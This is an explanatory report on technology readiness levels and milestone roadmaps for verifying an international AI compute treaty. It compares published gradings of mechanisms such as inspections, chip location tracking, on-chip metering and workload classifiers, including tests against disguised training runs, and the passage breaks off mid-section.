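# Readiness levels and milestone roadmaps for verifying an international AI agreement

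## What would be verified, and what a readiness level measures

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits or conditions the use of large amounts of AI computing power. No such treaty exists, but there are several drafts and a small technical literature on verification, meaning how one state could check that another complies. Much of the equipment for this is still under development. Since 2024, researchers have been grading verification tools by maturity, often on a nine-step scale that NASA devised, and writing roadmaps of what engineers must demonstrate before governments could rely on the tools. The published grades disagree in places, so this section explains what is being graded and what a grade means.

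### One example rule

Most drafts focus on training, the stage at which a developer builds a model by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over data. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

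Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in about a month, and sixteen would take about five years. The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would exceed it. The limit would need to be revised because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year.

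Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that obeyed such a rule alone would weaken its own AI industry and still face the hazards of everyone else's systems. US Vice President JD Vance raised the same concern when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, replying, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

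Compute thresholds already appear in domestic law. For example, the EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Unlike a domestic regulator, a rival state cannot demand records or prosecute developers who lie.

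A verifier also can't learn much by looking at the building. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying training rules, that harmful and harmless models train on the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, they use a lot of power, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Most proposals therefore start from the chips and work back to how they were used.

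### Prover and verifier

The literature uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it. In a treaty between the United States and China, each state would be the prover for data centers on its territory, including those of private companies, and a verifier for those on the other's. An international agency could also act as verifier, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

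Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", which may want to break the rule but only if it can still appear compliant. A high chance of detection may be enough against such a prover, even if the equipment doesn't make cheating impossible.

Both sides also have secrets. The prover wants to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its code and its data. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that the verifier may have to hide its tests, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons can itself contain such knowledge, and because a prover that has seen the questions can prepare a model to pass them.

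A prover could break the example rule by running a forbidden training job in a data center that inspectors know about and declaring it as something else, by diverting new chips before they reach any monitored site, or by keeping older chips at an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals along these lines and found that most of the attention had gone to the known data centers. This imbalance matters because a sensible cheater would choose the route least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part.

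### The main mechanisms

In this literature, a mechanism is any tool or procedure that gives a verifier evidence of compliance. The most familiar is the inspection, in which inspectors visit a data center, count the chips, look for signs of interference and set up cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods compares this to the START nuclear treaties. A challenge inspection extends the right of access to places the verifier finds suspicious.

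A chip registry assigns each advanced chip an identity and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Location checks test whether the chip is where the registry lists it. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer if the chip's secret key has never left the chip.

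On-chip metering does the counting inside the processor. In one group of designs that Ansari describes, the chip holds an allowance that shrinks as it computes, and the chip stops working properly if the allowance runs out before a new license arrives. Such metering is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a verification or enforcement function that the maker builds into an AI chip, its board or its enclosure.

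A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code it runs. The prover and the verifier both read a program in advance, the processor runs it on the prover's private data, and a digital signature shows that the result came from that program. The verifier learns, for example, whether a training run stayed under the limit, and should learn nothing else. Chip companies sell the same technology to cloud customers as "confidential computing".

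Network taps are devices outside the chip, on data cables, that record either the traffic or only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which is a short number that anyone with the data can compute but that can't be turned back into the data. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable between a data center and the outside world. The verifier receives the fingerprints and the prover stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the prover must deliver the matching data to a secure facility. Other machines there rerun the declared work to check whether it produces the declared result, a step called recomputation.

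A verifier can have a high chance of catching false records by checking only a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 challenges catch the prover 96 percent of the time, however much traffic the data center handles.

Power meters and other external sensors record a chip's electricity use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much computing the chip did, then subtracts the work the prover declared. A large remainder suggests an undeclared job. Infrared images taken from farther away can detect the heat of an undeclared data center.

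Finally, people can provide evidence. Whistleblower programs invite employees to report violations, and interviews may reveal inconsistencies even when the people interviewed don't intend to disclose a violation. Both methods rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group, and AI development teams are large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

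### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant equipment

Much of this hardware would be kept in buildings that the prover controls, so it might be made tamper-evident or tamper-resistant. Tamper-evident equipment shows that somebody has interfered with it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. It doesn't prevent interference, and it helps only if an inspector checks it. Tamper-resistant equipment also hinders the interference or responds to it, for example by erasing its secret keys when someone drills into the case. Many authors call this stronger kind "tamper-proof", although that term implies a stronger guarantee than "tamper-resistant".

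The choice affects how a treaty would run from day to day, because security features that are only tamper-evident need random inspections to back them up, as Baker and colleagues note. Ansari nevertheless argues that tamper evidence is the right standard between states, as it is for the IAEA. A national laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing so thousands of times is implausible, and the work leaves traces that inspectors can find. The argument is weaker against sabotage at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, because a design flaw would affect a whole production run without breaking any seals.

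### The nine readiness levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a score for how mature a technology is. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first version, with seven levels, in 1974. NASA did not formally define the levels until 1989 and expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s, according to its *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The definitions below come from *Technology Readiness Levels*, a short white paper (Mankins, 1995). For levels 6 and 8, the paper adds that the demonstration can take place on the ground or in space. A "breadboard" is a rough test assembly of parts.

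| Level | Original definition | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Scientists have described the underlying effect |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Somebody has proposed a use, so far without proof |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof-of-concept | Calculation and laboratory tests agree that the key part works |
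| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | The parts work together on a bench |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | A better-built assembly works in realistic conditions |
| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A representative prototype works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in a space environment | A prototype close to the final system works in the real setting |
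| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | The finished system has done its job in service |

Mankins had spacecraft in mind. Other bodies have adapted the wording. Level 7 of the Canadian government's version, ISED's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale*, requires a demonstration in an "operational environment", which could be a vehicle or an aircraft.

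A household electricity meter that sends its readings to the power company by radio can illustrate the middle of the scale. At level 3, engineers clamp a new sensor, without the rest of the meter, around a wire in the laboratory and find that its signal follows the current as they had calculated. At level 4, they connect the sensor to a processor and a radio as loose parts on a bench, and the assembly correctly measures the electricity a heater uses. At level 5, they build a sturdier version and run it in a test chamber with heat, damp and the uneven voltage of a real street. At level 6, they run a complete prototype in its case in a test house full of appliances. At level 7, the company installs near-final meters in occupied homes and compares their readings with those of the old meters.

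Moving up the readiness levels can take years even for something simple. NASA's example is the chevron, the noise-reducing saw-toothed edge on some jet engine nozzles. It went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

A readiness level applies to a particular design. Mankins notes that a new engine for an existing launch vehicle does not inherit the vehicle's level 9 but starts at a lower level. A proven power meter redesigned for treaty use would also start lower. One known fault of the scale for treaty verifiers is that the meter can reach a higher level without anyone having tried to cheat it.

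### Levels, milestones and gates

A readiness level describes how far a technology has come but does not determine what should happen next. NASA usually moves its aeronautics work from fundamental research to systems research at level 3 or 4, but it has no firm rule. Mankins wrote that demonstrations at levels 6 and 7 are done more to give managers confidence than to meet the needs of research.

Planners who want to tie decisions to results need something more specific than a readiness level. A milestone is a capability that engineers must demonstrate before the next stage of a roadmap begins. For the electricity meter, it might be billing a whole street from radio readings alone. A gate is a test with stated criteria that a prototype must pass before it moves to the next stage. For example, a hundred meters might have to run for ninety days with every reading within one percent of a reference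 instrument. A meter that everyone rates at level 6 could still fail that test.

For the example rule, a milestone might be that inspectors can confirm, without seeing any model weights, that a data center has run no training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A gate for the same equipment would have to specify in numbers how large a hidden run the test includes, how often the equipment must catch it, and how many false alarms are acceptable. It would also have to state what tools and how much time the people trying to hide the run may have.

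## Published gradings of verification mechanisms

Researchers published five gradings of verification mechanisms between August 2024 and April 2026. Four cover a wide range of mechanisms, and one covers the components of a single design. The researchers broadly agree that inspectors could start visiting data centers soon, and that chips that count their own computing in a way a rival state could trust are much further off. For the mechanisms in between, the grades often differ, mostly because the researchers asked different questions or defined a mechanism's scope differently.

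### What each scale measures

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, estimated whether each of ten methods needs little, some or a significant amount of further research. They collected the methods from the literature on AI and arms control and from informal interviews with experts, and they warn that the process was not systematic. Many of the estimates rest on precedent, and for whistleblower programs and financial intelligence they give no reason other than past use. For data center inspections, they write that the expertise exists but inspectors need to know what standards to require. Location tracking and chip-based reporting, in which a chip signals forbidden use, both need further research on hardware.

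A mechanism's past success can be a misleading guide to how well it would work under a treaty, because the conditions would be different. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an employee of a secret state AI project might have no way to contact a verifier.

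In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) listed 37 entries for locating AI chips and many more for checking how the chips are used. They worked from the literature and discussions with experts. Their grades assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks, and an opponent state that may spend billions of dollars to defeat the mechanisms.

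*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 interventions, including both equipment and policy steps such as mandatory reporting. Its three grades have the same names as Scher and Thiergart's but different definitions.

| Grade | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High | No major technological hurdles | No technological hurdles |
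| Medium | Some innovation needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year | Significant effort needed for real-world use |
| Low | Politically intractable, or a very difficult technological project | No functional prototype, and important aspects still undefined |

Scher and Thiergart grade mechanisms by how much work remains, while Barnett and colleagues grade them by what exists today, so a device that nobody has built could receive a Medium from the former and a Low from the latter without contradiction. Scher and Thiergart also give a Low to mechanisms that governments would be unlikely to accept, so their Low doesn't always mean the engineering is hard. They have "low confidence" in most of their grades and call them quick estimates. Barnett and colleagues call theirs "preliminary best estimates".

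Ansari reviewed the 2022–2026 literature on compute governance and engineering work on secure hardware and chip supply chains, then merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari's is the only one of the four broad gradings that uses technology readiness levels, which it groups into four tiers. Ansari graded each mechanism by the most advanced state found in public documents, and chose the more cautious reading where those documents disagreed.

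### Ansari's four tiers

Some entries in the table below need explanation. In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party signed proof, for example that the chip is running approved software. Proof of training is a record of saved model snapshots, which a verifier checks by rerunning parts of the training. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a design in which a second processor beside the AI chip checks the chip's work against agreed rules. Under multiparty control, a training run can start only after several parties, such as governments, have approved it cryptographically.

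| Tier | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (TRL 7–9) | Cloud providers' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; trade data analysis | Physical inspection | Cloud access control; export controls; licensing that relies on developers' reports; monitoring of chip factories and limits on chipmaking equipment |
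| Near-term (TRL 4–6) | Workload classification that resists evasion; power monitoring that can single out AI; customer identity checks; software-based location tracking; chip registry | Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Networking limits outside the chip; comprehensive controls on chip production |
| Requires R&D (TRL 2–3) | On-chip metering; location tracking in tamper-resistant hardware | TEE attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG; remote attestation that resists states | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licensing that the hardware enforces |
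| Speculative (TRL 1) | None | Multiparty control of training runs | Networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, on political grounds |

The table uses the grades in Ansari's text. Ansari's own summary table is shorter and differs slightly. For example, it puts all supply chain controls in the near-term tier.

Nine of the 20 mechanisms appear in two tiers because the grade depends on the version. Workload classification, for example, uses readings such as power use and network traffic to infer whether chips are training an AI model. Researchers have reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested their classifiers on jobs that an operator deliberately disguised. Ansari still places the evasion-resistant version in the near-term tier, which starts at level 4, where the parts must already work together in a laboratory. Without systematic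 tests on disguised jobs, level 2 or 3 would be easier to defend.

Power monitoring raises a similar doubt, because electricity meters are mature but methods for inferring computing activity from electricity use are not. Ansari puts coarse power monitoring in the top tier, partly because data centers already meter their electricity, but found no published study of how often it would mistake other work for AI training. Wasil and colleagues, whom Ansari cites on this method, call it "unproven in practice". Scher and Thiergart gave a Medium to a related check, which compares a site's power use with what its declared chips should draw.

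### What a treaty would need

Ansari also scored how well each mechanism suits four settings, on a three-step scale from strong fit to limited applicability. The settings are domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can rely largely on existing tools, such as cloud companies' records and customer identity checks. Two rival states need evidence that doesn't depend on trust, so Ansari favors location tracking, remote attestation and supply-chain controls for them. Companies that regulate themselves can use only what a single firm can adopt without a legal mandate.

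Ansari's core list for a multilateral treaty contains physical inspection, supply chain controls, on-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG and hardware off-switches. The last four require R&D, which is the basis for Ansari's central finding that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature.

The finding holds for those four mechanisms but not for the whole list. Several of the mechanisms a treaty needs are among the least mature, but inspection and some supply chain controls are deployable. Ansari also gives high treaty scores to chip registries and power monitoring, because they resemble what the IAEA already does, and versions of both are deployable or near-term.

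Barnett and colleagues reached a similar result by examining five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI development, including two of their own, and judging which interventions each requires. Most of the plans rely on interventions with Low readiness.

Both results depend on a disputable judgment about what is necessary. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often replace missing technology. If a state admits inspectors and lets them install cameras, for example, there is less need for chips that report their own location. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a scheme with two main parts could work within a few years. Operators would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centers, and a separate data center, verified by both sides, would run checks without revealing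 secrets. If such a scheme works, a treaty could start without meters inside the AI chips, and the immaturity of on-chip metering would matter less than Ansari suggests.

### Disagreements in the middle of the range

Barnett and colleagues graded 15 interventions High, 12 Medium and 8 Low. The High group includes tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, spotting new chip factories and verifying that existing factories have shut down. The Medium group includes moving AI chips into a small number of declared data centers and developing chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. The Low group includes location tracking through secure hardware, monitoring through hardware or software, and checking that new chips contain the required governance mechanisms.

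Barnett and colleagues grade inspections of chip factories as Medium, while Scher and Thiergart grade them as High. The grades may differ partly because they cover different tasks. Scher and Thiergart grade the examination of chip designs separately, as Medium, and confirming that a design has no hidden flaw is harder than counting a factory's output.

The grades for data-center-level monitoring are harder to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues rate it High, but their entry combines kill switches, limits on the network links between chips, and workload classification from external measurements. Scher and Thiergart agree that the network limits would be easy to build, but doubt that external measurements could expose a state that wanted to hide its work. For instance, the start of a large training run can cause a surge in power use, but the operator could hide it by adding servers gradually.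 Counting the chips in a job is rated Low because a state can split one large job into many small ones.

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a version with temporary access. Inspectors would see the code and record power and network readings while the operator ran permitted jobs. Later they would compare new readings with the recorded ones and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart rated this version High, although they were unsure how stable the patterns would be over time. The single High rating from Barnett and colleagues therefore covers techniques with different prospects against a hostile state.

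### Grading the components of one design

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, has a separate grading for the flexHEG design. Several parties would jointly approve updates to the rules that the design's second processor applies, so the hardware could limit the total FLOP of a training run today and enforce another agreed rule later.

The memo divides the design into four layers: the secure processor, the information it receives, tamper detection with self-disablement, and a power source that works offline. One component within these layers analyzes a planned computation to find the maximum number of operations it could perform. Another, the interlock, makes instructions pass through the secure processor before they reach the AI chip. Others include performance counters, a protected clock, authenticated messages from the secure processors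 on other chips and, optionally, a way to prove location.

The memo color-codes the readiness of these mechanisms, with red for level 2, orange for 3, yellow for 4, purple for 5 and blue for 6. The stated goal was to bring all of the mechanisms to level 7 or above.

Grading components rather than whole mechanisms shows engineers where work is needed. But a system can't be more mature than the least mature part it depends on, and connecting the parts takes further work, which the memo lists as a separate type of project. Ansari can therefore place flexHEG at level 2 or 3 even if some of its components have reached level 6.

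The memo was also an appeal to funders and engineering teams, so its authors had a reason to present the work as achievable. They believed that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In June 2025, a longer technical report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, still listed the enclosure, the secure processor and automated checking of the rules as future work. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks.

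### Inspection, location tracking and metering compared

The table below compares the four broad gradings on three mechanisms. It leaves out the flexHEG memo, which grades components rather than complete mechanisms. None of the three earlier gradings has an entry for on-chip metering alone, so the last column gives the closest match.

| Grading | Data center inspection | Chip location tracking | On-chip metering |
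|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Expertise exists; standards still needed | Further hardware research needed | Further research on hardware, firmware and drivers needed (chip-based reporting) |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | High (checking the identity and number of chips) | High for timed replies to servers; Medium for flexHEG | Medium (flexHEG, or licenses in the firmware of current chips) |
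| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | High | Low (secure hardware) | Low (monitoring through hardware-enabled mechanisms) |
| Ansari, 2026 | Currently deployable | Near-term for software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |

Inspection ranks at or near the top in all four gradings, but the high grades apply mainly to counting chips. A count shows how much computing a site could do, but not whether the site stayed below the example limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run, and trustworthy logs depend on the kind of hardware that scores poorly elsewhere in the table. More demanding inspections are also less mature. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is described there as not yet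 feasible.

Ansari's "near-term" grade for location tracking looks much more favorable than the Low from Barnett and colleagues, mostly because they graded different methods. Ansari's grade covers timed replies produced by software alone. It relies on an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Barnett and colleagues graded tracking through secure hardware features and gave flexHEG as their example.

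Ansari grades location hardware with strong tamper resistance separately, as "requires R&D". That tier covers technology without working prototypes, which is close to how Barnett and colleagues define Low, so the two gradings agree when they address the same kind of equipment. Scher and Thiergart also fit this reading, since they grade timed replies High and the flexHEG version Medium. Scher also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Barnett. If that paper's Low applied to timed replies, Scher would have moved from the top grade to the bottom one in eight months.

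Some real disagreement may remain. Barnett and colleagues cite Brass and Aarne when describing hardware-enabled tracking, so they may have meant their grade to include timed replies. The software method also depends on the chip's secret key, which Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips probably couldn't protect against a capable state with physical access. Rivals in a treaty would have to assume they face such a state, so the lower grade is safer for planning.

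The differing grades for on-chip metering can both be right, because they use different scales. Scher and Thiergart gave it a Medium because they thought a team of modest size could solve the remaining problems. Barnett and colleagues gave it a Low because they knew of no functional prototype. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its makers designed the counters for debugging, not as a meter, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers a meter that relies on these counters the weakest of three proposed designs against deliberate cheating.

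### How independent the grades are

The four gradings produce a similar ranking, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the authors overlap. Peter Barnett co-wrote the paper by Wasil and colleagues before leading the 2025 study. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the 2024 report with Thiergart and the 2025 study. Scher and Thiergart also thank Barnett, Abecassis and Tom Reed, the second author of the Wasil paper, for discussion or feedback.

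Ansari worked separately but relied on the earlier grades. Ansari supports the top grade for inspection with Barnett and colleagues' grade of High and Wasil and colleagues' judgment that inspections need some research but no breakthrough. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' grade of Low as evidence that no functional prototype exists. Barnett and colleagues list their grades in a table without giving a reason for each one. Ansari's agreement with them adds little to what they had already said. Several of the gradings also draw on the same few studies of secure chips and location tracking.

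Ansari states that the ratings come from one author's assessment of the literature, "rather than from formal expert elicitation or independent technology readiness review". In a formal elicitation, many specialists separately answer the same defined questions, and the results include how much their answers differ. None of the five publications reports a formal elicitation. Wasil and colleagues interviewed experts informally, and Scher and Thiergart discussed the subject with experts, but neither publication reports how much the experts disagreed.

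This kind of evidence is most useful for finding gaps. If several people who follow the field closely know of no working prototype, there probably isn't a public one, and a single counterexample would correct them. However, Ansari warns that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The favorable grades are less informative. "Currently deployable" means that somebody already uses a similar system, often with a cooperative operator. It doesn't measure how often the system would catch a state that cheats or wrongly flag an honest one.

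### Which grades later work has overtaken

In March 2026, MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Barnett work, published a summary of the 2024 report. The summary repeats the report's judgments that states could begin inspections almost immediately and that remote location tracking still needs better protection against tampering, but it adds no new test of either.

The grade for inference-only chips is more complicated because commercial chips have advanced, but the version a treaty would need still has to be designed. A chip that could only do inference, which means running a finished model, would make large training runs on it impossible. MIRI notes that the market for chips specialized in inference has grown since 2024. These chips would probably train models inefficiently, if at all, but their makers didn't design them to stop a determined state from trying.

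A technology can keep a high readiness grade even as it stops serving its purpose. Network limits, for example, have become less attractive but no harder to build. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart singled them out as especially promising. Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, so inspectors could allow fast links only within small groups. By 2026, Ansari was reporting that startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Other researchers had shown that large-scale training could work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart had warned that such progress might make the limits ineffective.

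The evidence on trusted execution environments is also getting old. Ansari grades their use for verifying AI workloads as "requires R&D", partly because the protection did not extend across several chips at once. That point comes from a 2024 report, which also described Nvidia's plans for broader support in its next generation of chips. If newer hardware provides that support, this grade should be among the first to be revised.

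A more serious problem with Ansari's list is that none of its 20 mechanisms is a network tap, the approach that Cankaya and colleagues propose. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centers. Both proposals offer options that Ansari's tiers don't cover, and they weaken the argument that a treaty must wait for a new generation of chips, although neither proves that retrofitting works.

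Ansari lists export controls in the top tier, as deployable, but the US agency that runs them, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is having serious difficulties. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the agency was struggling to carry out and enforce its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

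## Why technology readiness scales fit treaty verification poorly

The readiness scale suits spacecraft better than treaty equipment. A spacecraft has to withstand vacuum, heat and radiation, but a device that verifies a compute treaty also has to withstand a state that wants to cheat and deliberately looks for the device's weakest part. A verification device can therefore reach a high readiness level and still fail against the state it was built to monitor. Tests published in 2026 show how much this matters for one verification mechanism, workload classification.

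### The argument

The objection has four premises:

1. A readiness level records what a technology has done and under what conditions.
2. From level 5 upward, those conditions must resemble the ones in which the technology will be used.
3. In treaty verification, the prover controls many of those conditions and can change them to defeat the equipment.
4. Engineers have mostly tested the equipment with operators who had no reason to interfere.

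If all four hold, a high level says little about how the equipment would perform against a state that cheats.

The first two premises come from official guidance. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering guidance, describes a level as a "performance history". Levels 5 and 6 require a "relevant environment", and NASA warns that an environment relevant to one application may not be relevant to another. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the office that audits the US federal government, is stricter and defines a relevant environment as one that simulates the "most stressing aspects" of real use.

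The third premise sets a treaty apart. Engineers can estimate the worst radiation a satellite will encounter and test the satellite at twice that dose. Deception has no such maximum, because the prover owns the building, the power supply and the computers, and can practice on its own chips until it finds a disguise that works.

The fourth premise is a claim about past tests, so new tests can overturn it. Even where it holds, cooperative tests are useful for ruling sensors out, because a sensor that can't recognize training when nobody is hiding it isn't worth trying against a hostile state.

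### Workload classification against evasion

Under the example rule, a workload classifier could expose a forbidden training run that a data center had declared as inference.

The 95 percent accuracy that Ansari reports came from classifiers trained on records such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset. They used a cluster's power consumption, its network traffic, and how hard each chip's processor and memory were working. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers. The operators were also cooperative, so Ansari rated the mechanism one tier lower for use against evasion. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic tests of that use.

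Two have appeared since. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models. In each of five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training, then retrained a classifier to catch them. This produced 20 families of disguise. In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier's inner workings. To simulate a disguise new to the verifier, they trained the classifier on all but one family and tested it on the one left out.

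| Test by Rahman and Tajdari | Identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work of a kind the classifier had not seen | 97.6% on average |
| First-round disguises, against a classifier trained only on ordinary work | 6–96% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, after training on the others | 95.2% on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises from an evader who had studied the classifier | 43–87% |

No one could have predicted the other figures from the first alone. Some results did favor the verifier. On machines with up to eight chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of training that the evader had spread over several chips. The disguised training that was hardest to catch ran on single chips, which matters less to a treaty because large training runs need thousands of chips.

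All these figures depend on true readings, but an operator who controls the software could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only with three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the chip's counters, a signed channel to the verifier, and a secure startup that stops the operator from replacing the classifier.

A verifier could instead bring its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models left out of its training data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy.

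Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, again testing the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the classifier's training. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which a determined state might accept.

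In the earlier study, Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy was 98.2 percent over all their data. Their average for unfamiliar disguises was 92.2 percent, including the evader with inside knowledge. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their own results with the 98.2 percent figure, which they mislabel as the average for unfamiliar disguises.

A third approach assumes that the prover may have modified both the chip and its host computer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring timing and memory behavior without relying on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters. These measurements can indicate that a chip is really computing.

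After these tests, level 4 is a defensible grade for software that classifies readings when the readings are trustworthy. The complete mechanism is less mature because it also needs equipment that keeps the readings trustworthy while a state has physical access to the equipment.

### What a level leaves out

A readiness level can also go out of date. Intel built SGX, a trusted execution environment, into commercial processors, so SGX had the record of use that level 9 requires. Researchers then broke it repeatedly, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and Ansari treats this history as a warning. On a literal reading of the scale, SGX would stay at the same level, because the attacks did not erase its record of use.

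Under NASA's guidance, a proven system that moves to a new architecture and environment drops to level 5, at least at first. A published attack also changes a system's environment, because any opponent can then use the attack. GAO describes readiness assessments as judgments at a specific point in time, and *SMART* (2022), a readiness method written with the EU's network security directive in mind, recommends repeating them as threats change. A lower grade could be expensive for verification hardware, because if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into a chip, the owner may have to replace the chip.

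Grading a component on its own can also overstate how ready the whole system is, because NASA gives a system the level of its least mature part. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier runs on real chips today, but a treaty version would also need protected counters and a signed channel, which are less mature and would lower the system's level.

Readiness levels don't include error rates either. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of permitted work. In a data center with 10,000 chips, all doing permitted work, it would raise about 300 false alarms each time it checked every chip. The verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more hidden training.

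A verification device could pass every readiness level and still reveal the prover's secrets. Power probes are an example, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the architecture and weights of models. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second but found that their classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer samples. A treaty could therefore require a slower probe, though Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether it would leak less.

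Finally, a device that works may be impossible to make in sufficient numbers or unacceptable to one of the states. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, lead time and the variety of chips and networks among the open problems, alongside privacy and tampering by states. More engineering would not remove objections based on sovereignty. Ansari notes that the designers of flexHEG considered fully automatic checking on the chip unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

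### Naming the adversary

One reply is that the scale works if graders apply the term "relevant environment" strictly. By GAO's definition, a treaty device that has never been tested against evasion has not been tested under the most stressing conditions, so it does not qualify for level 6. Graders would only have to name the adversary, for example by writing "level 6 against companies, level 3 against states" instead of giving a single number.

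Ansari's analysis of threats provides three categories for this.

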